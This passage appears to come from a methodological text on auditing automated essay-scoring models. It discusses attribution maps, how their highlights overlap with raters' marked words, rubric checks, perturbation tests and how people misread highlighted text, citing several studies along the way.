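Mapping every word of a 300-word essay this way takes 30,000 requests, with five replacements for each word and 20 replies to each version. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 20 replies per version are only enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 points, and detecting 0.1 would take about 190. Testing 300 words at the usual 5 per cent level would also flag about 15 that have no effect. Deleting each of 25 sentences takes 520 requests at 20 replies per version, which is more practical for one disputed essay. Testing a suspected cue across many essays takes even fewer requests, because the noise averages out. With 200 pairs and one reply to each version, or 400 requests, run-to-run variation of this size adds only about 0.1 points of uncertainty either side of the average effect.

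Rewriting can also test the model's stated reasons. If the comment criticises weak evidence in the second paragraph, the auditor can strengthen that evidence in one copy of the essay and, in another, make an equally long improvement to something the comment didn't criticise. The first change should raise the mark more. If both raise it equally over a few dozen essays, students gain no more from following the comments than from improving something else.

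## Judging highlighted text against the rubric and the raters' reasons

Once a heat map has passed the deletion tests and rewriting has confirmed its main cues, the auditor knows some of what the scorer responds to. To judge whether those cues are good reasons for a mark, the auditor has to compare the highlighted text with the rubric and with the parts of the essay that a rater would point to.

### Overlap with the words that people mark

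The most direct comparison is to ask people to mark the words that justify a score and count how many of them the map also highlights. *Analytic Score Prediction and Justification Identification in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Mizumoto, Ouchi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the usual measures with the answer "A carbon filament was used". The annotator marks "A carbon filament" and the model highlights "filament was". One of the model's two words is correct, so precision is 0.5. The model found one of the annotator's three words, so recall is 0.33. The F-score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.40. The Jaccard coefficient, or intersection over union, is another common measure. It divides the number of shared words by the number of words marked by the annotator, the model or both, which here gives 1/4, or 0.25.

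Mizumoto and colleagues collected 12,600 short answers that Japanese high school students gave to six reading questions. Each question has three or four criteria with a fixed number of points, and annotators marked the phrase that earned the points for each one. The researchers then trained a recurrent network to give these phrases high attention weights, by adding a second term to the loss for each criterion:

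$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}(\alpha_{i,t} - a_{i,t})^2$$

Here $\alpha_{i,t}$ is the attention weight on word t of answer i, $a_{i,t}$ is 1 if the annotator marked that word and 0 if not, and λ sets the importance of the second term. Training on the marked phrases raised the average QWK on the criterion scores from 0.52 to 0.61 with 25 annotated answers, and from 0.79 to 0.82 with 200.

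Marked phrases are therefore useful for training, but once used that way they lose much of their value for an audit. If a network is trained to highlight what annotators highlight, a high overlap between its highlights and theirs mainly shows that the training worked.

A comparison is more informative if the scorer has never had access to the marked words, as in Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?* They fine-tuned BERT on short answers from a second Hewlett Foundation competition and chose the three questions on which it agreed best with the raters (QWK of 0.83 to 0.89). Twenty people with teaching experience then graded 60 answers between them, with ten graders per answer, and marked the words that raised or lowered each answer's quality. The researchers ranked the words in each answer by BERT's attention weights, left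 out stop words (very common words such as "the"), and calculated the Jaccard coefficient between BERT's words and those each grader had marked.

| Comparison | Random words | BERT's attention |
|---|---|---|
| All marked words | 0.149 | 0.252 |
| Words that raised the quality | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Words that lowered the quality | 0.120 | 0.174 |
| High-scoring answers | 0.160 | 0.275 |
| Low-scoring answers | 0.136 | 0.224 |

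If two people each pick ten words and have four in common, the coefficient is 4/16, or 0.25. Random choice would give them two or three in common. So BERT's attention overlaps with the graders' choices more than chance would predict, but most of the words still differ.

The overlap also depended little on whether the scores were correct. It was 0.254 when BERT and the grader were both right or both wrong, and 0.248 when only one of them was right. A grader and a model can evidently give weight to the same phrase and score it differently. Attention weights are a weak form of attribution, and a better method might separate these cases more clearly, but the result is a reason not to treat overlap as a measure of sound scoring.

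Highlighting words also works better for good answers than for bad ones. Graders highlighted nothing in 19 per cent of their assessments of low-scoring answers, compared with 3 per cent for high-scoring ones. One likely reason is that answers often lose marks for leaving something out, which graders cannot highlight and an attribution map cannot show.

### Overlap on longer answers

Törnqvist, Mahamud and colleagues (2023), in *ExASAG*, compared SHAP and integrated gradients on answers closer in length to an essay. The answers came from exams in a data mining course at Stockholm University and averaged 155 words. A relative of BERT trained on scientific papers classified each answer as satisfactory or not. For 200 answers, annotators marked the phrases and sentences that justified their own verdicts.

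The software calculated each sentence's attribution by averaging the attributions of its content words. It then selected as many sentences as the annotator had used and measured the overlap in content words. The table shows how often the overlap exceeded each threshold.

| Overlap above | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 62% |
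| 0.5 | 45% | 46% |

The paper also reports F-scores of 0.62 and 0.63 at the threshold of 0.5. Precision is always 1 in this calculation, so the F-scores add no information beyond r, the share of answers above the threshold. The F-score is 2r/(1 + r), so a share of 0.45 gives 0.62. In a trial on 20 answers, the two annotators had an F-score of 0.81 with each other. If the researchers calculated it in the same way, the annotators' overlap exceeded 0.5 in 68 per cent of those answers, well above the share for either method.

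Törnqvist and colleagues give no figures for random sentences, but a rough estimate is possible. The annotators marked about 50 words per answer, or a third of an answer of average length. If a random selection covers the same share p of the text, the expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For p = 1/3 this is 0.2. Both methods exceeded 0.2 in over four in five answers, so they probably did better than chance. The margin is uncertain because the sample left out the questions with the longest answers, and the marked phrases would make up a larger share of shorter answers.

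Both this study and the one by Zeng and colleagues leave out stop words. Törnqvist and colleagues assume that these words matter little to the classification. In an audit for superficial features, leaving them out removes some of the evidence, since "to" and "of" were among the most credited words in Singla and colleagues' maps. A scorer that relied heavily on function words could still do well in the comparison. Törnqvist and colleagues acknowledge that their processing may make the highlights more useful to a grader but less accurate in showing what the model relies on.

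Other comparisons rank the attribution methods differently. Lottridge, Woolf and colleagues (2023), in *The Use of Annotations to Explain Labels*, found that integrated gradients agreed with human annotations better than LIME on most measures, though neither method agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Their model detected responses that warranted a crisis alert rather than scoring writing, and the evidence for an alert may well be a single phrase. Sato, Funayama and colleagues, in *根拠箇所に基づく自動採点結果の説明*, a Japanese paper on explaining automated scores, found that attention weights were the most plausible explanation and integrated gradients the most faithful, although integrated gradients was about as plausible as attention.

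### Reading many maps against a rubric

Measuring overlap requires someone to mark every answer. Asazuma, Funayama and colleagues (2023) reduced this work in *記述式答案採点モデルの採点基準に対する整合性の検証*, a Japanese paper on checking scorers against their rubrics. They trained BERT-based scorers on one question from a public set of Japanese short answers and computed integrated gradients for the training answers. They then grouped answers with similar attributions into five clusters and compared examples from each cluster with the rubric.

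For the model that predicted the total score, four of the clusters centred on expressions from the rubric, such as "Western" and "persuade". The fifth contained answers with little in common, and reading them individually revealed no problem. A second model predicted a separate score for each criterion. Criterion B awards five points for the idea that other people think differently from oneself. The model's scores on this criterion agreed with the raters' at a QWK of 0.915, and most of the positive attribution went to expressions that fit the criterion. But "Western culture", which belongs to criterion A, had strongly negative attributions.

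Asazuma and colleagues conclude that the model may be using a phrase that has nothing to do with criterion B. Overlap figures could easily have failed to show this, because the right phrases were highlighted too. However, the evidence is only a visual reading of the maps for one question. A stronger test would be to remove "Western culture" from a few hundred answers and check whether the score for criterion B rises.

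### Scoring each sentence directly

Another approach builds the explanation into the scorer. In *Through the Sentence Lens*, Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach (2026) argue that existing explanation methods either give counterintuitive results or are too complex for classroom use. They train models to score individual sentences, so a teacher can see the predicted quality of each sentence instead of its share of the essay's final score.

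Raters mark whole essays rather than individual sentences, so the researchers used ablation, or removing parts of the text, to derive "pseudo scores" for sentences from the essay scores. They trained models on these pseudo scores and tested them on ASAP and on MEWS, a collection of essays by secondary school learners of English. For language quality, most of the sentence-level models performed about as well as a model that scores whole essays. For content, the results were better on prompts with shorter texts.

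A reader can judge the grammar of "Libraries should keep these books" from the sentence alone, but its contribution to the content depends on whether the student has already said the same thing. If a scorer averaged its sentence scores, an auditor would know exactly how much each sentence contributed, but the scorer could not assess organisation because the average would be the same in any sentence order. The sentence scores still need checking against human judgement, because the model that produces them was trained on pseudo scores that no rater gave. Mora Melanchthon and colleagues compare the sentence-level output with a human baseline for this reason.

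### Sensible maps of bad scoring and odd maps of good scoring

A map can highlight the right words even if the scorer uses them badly. For example, a map of "Censorship in libraries is important because libraries have books and censorship" that colours "censorship", "libraries" and "books" looks reasonable, since the essay question is about these things, but the sentence gives no real reason for its claim. The map might colour the same words in "Libraries should reject censorship, because readers can leave a book on the shelf", which does give a reason.

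To test whether a scorer rewards the argument or only the topic words, an auditor can compare sentences with versions that keep the topic words but destroy the argument. If the original sentences score no better over many pairs, the scorer treats the topic words as keywords. Measuring the overlap between the highlighted words and those marked by raters would not reveal this, because a rater who likes the argument may well mark topic words such as "libraries" and "censorship" too.

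Rubrics sometimes ask for keywords. In an example from Mizumoto and colleagues, one criterion gives two points for mentioning "Western culture". A scorer that looks for this phrase applies that criterion correctly. High overlap on short answers is therefore weak evidence about essay scorers, because essay rubrics usually ask for reasoning as well as content.

The opposite mistake is to reject a map because it looks strange. In "If the library had removed the book, I would never have learned about the war", a map might colour "had", "would" and "have" and leave "library" and "war" white. The coloured words form a conditional that students often get wrong, and a rubric for Conventions may reward the student for getting it right. The map may therefore be reasonable, even though many auditors would suspect a fault.

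To check, the auditor can rewrite the sentence as "If the library has removed the book, I would never had learned about the war". This keeps the same number of words and nearly the same function words, but the grammar is wrong. A lower score would suggest that the colours reflected grammar. If the score stays the same, it may depend on the number of common words or on the length they add to the essay. Leaving stop words out of the map would hide both possibilities. Stop-word lists also often include "not", and removing it makes "Libraries should not remove these books" identical to its opposite.

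### When the raters reward the same feature

A scorer can learn its raters' biases, so a dark green "plethora" may faithfully show that the scorer rewards rare words, even though the rubric doesn't mention vocabulary. But the auditor can't tell from the map whether the raters preferred rare words or whether rare words only correlated with high scores in the training essays.

Biased marks are a realistic concern. Besides the link between human scores and length, Zeng and colleagues cite studies in which students' ethnicity and gender, and the order in which teachers saw the answers, affected grading. None of these influences would appear in a rater's reasons. A rater who gave a higher mark because of the word "plethora" is more likely to underline the main argument than that word.

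The people who mark the reasons often did not give the training scores. In Mizumoto and colleagues' data, professional raters gave each answer a total score. Other annotators later divided that total into criterion scores, which had to add up to it, and marked the phrases that earned them. The marked phrases are therefore the annotators' reconstruction of the raters' decisions. The graders in Zeng and colleagues' study matched one of the two original scores only 57 per cent of the time, so their reasons may also differ from the original raters' reasons.

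Raters' marks in a matched-pair test can show whether the scorer's reliance on a superficial feature comes from the raters, provided that they are like those who produced the training scores. If replacing common words with rare ones raises the raters' marks as much as the scorer's, the scorer has learned the raters' habit of rewarding rare words, and training it on more of their marks would only reinforce that habit. The agency would have to instruct the raters differently and collect new marks.

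This assumes that the rise is undeserved. If the rubric rewards precise vocabulary and the rare words are more precise, both the raters and the scorer may be right. Comparing the scorer with raters cannot show whether the rise is deserved, so someone has to compare the altered essays with the rubric.

### How people read coloured words

Highlighted text can mislead readers even when the highlighting is faithful and the scorer is sound. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words in different shades of red. They told participants that the colours showed each word's importance to a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Participants then rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The colours were random, because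 the researchers wanted to study how people interpret highlighting regardless of what produced it.

The depth of colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people did use the map. But several things that should not have mattered also had an effect:

- **Word length.** With the other factors held constant, ratings rose with a word's length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise occurs because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
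- **The reader's own opinion.** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, apparently because participants partly answered what would have mattered to them. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would be important.
- **The surrounding colours.** Ratings depended on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence, and were lower in longer sentences.
- **Practice.** Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.

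The first two effects could mislead anyone auditing an essay scorer. "Plethora" may look more important than "of" because it is longer, even if both have the same attribution. This would strengthen a suspicion that the scorer rewards difficult words. A teacher may also dismiss a coloured comma as irrelevant to good writing, even though the scorer responds to it. Some participants treated very pale colours as no colour at all, so a reader could miss the credit a scorer gives for essay length when that credit is spread over 300 words.

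The researchers repeated the experiment twice, first in German with 25 participants and a fact-checking task, then in English with 60 participants and real attributions from integrated gradients. Only word length had a distorting effect in all three experiments. Sentence length and practice had an effect in the first two, and colour rank had one in both English experiments.

The last experiment also compared three displays. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with a bar above each word, and 50 with colours that software had adjusted to offset the expected misreading. The bars removed the effect of word length, since a bar's size does not depend on the number of letters. The adjusted colours removed the effect of practice but replaced the word-length distortion with a different one. Most of the other distortions remained, and people shown the bars still judged a word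 by its rank in the sentence.

The participants were not teachers, and reading one short sentence is different from reading a 300-word essay. It would still be sensible for an auditor to work from bars or a sorted list of values, and to use coloured text mainly to find the words in context. If the auditor compares coloured essays, the same shade should represent the same number of points in each.

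Highlighting may also affect how people grade. Zeng and colleagues randomly divided ten of their graders into two groups and showed one group BERT's highlighted words, with a warning that some might be unhelpful. That group agreed with the original scores at a QWK of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for the other group, but took 55 seconds per answer instead of 42. With five people in each group, the 0.03 difference in agreement could easily be chance, but the difference in time was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the warning made the graders examine the text more carefully.

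*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026) found that telling people how SHAP works significantly increased their subjective trust in essay scores from a language model. Participants' skill in computational thinking did not change the size of this effect. Higher trust is good only if the scores are trustworthy. To find out whether disclosure helps people judge a scorer, researchers would have to include a defective one and see whether trust in it falls, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their dog-breed classifier.

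### Attribution in a validity argument

In educational testing, validity concerns how people interpret and use a score. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education published the main professional reference, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, in 2014. Hemenway and Wolfe rely on the *Standards* and a 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues when they ask for evidence, beyond agreement with raters, that the scoring process reflects the construct.

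One way to organise such evidence is to write out the steps between an essay and the use of its score, and to support each step separately. Agreement with raters supports the claim that a trained person would have given about the same mark. The next claim is that the mark reflects the qualities named in the rubric. Hemenway and Wolfe cite Hannah and colleagues (2023), who call this step the explanation inference and ask whether the features behind the score are relevant to the construct. Attribution belongs at this step because it is evidence about what the score depends on. Claims that the student would do as well on another question or cope with essays at university need separate evidence.

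A map provides only part of the support that the explanation inference needs. The auditor also has to show that the map is faithful, and that changing the qualities in the rubric changes the score while changing superficial features does not. The raters' marks must follow the rubric too, or the scorer will have learned the wrong standard. Repeating the checks for different groups of students is also worthwhile, because a cue such as rare vocabulary may accompany good writing in one group but not in another.

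The scorer must also respond to everything that the rubric covers. Riordan, Bichler and colleagues, in *Analyzing automated content scoring for knowledge integration in science explanations*, hold that reliable scoring and feedback need both high accuracy and coverage of the construct. If a rubric covers ideas, language and organisation but the scorer responds only to ideas and language, every highlighted word may be relevant even though the scorer ignores organisation.

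Matching features to the rubric is not sufficient evidence either. Hemenway and Wolfe designed several of their composite features with the rubrics in mind, and they call the resulting match descriptive rather than independent validation.

If one of these checks fails, the agency can narrow its claim. For example, if the scorer responds correctly to grammar and relevant reasons but gives the same marks when sentences are out of order, the agency could report the score as a measure of language and content and have a person mark organisation.
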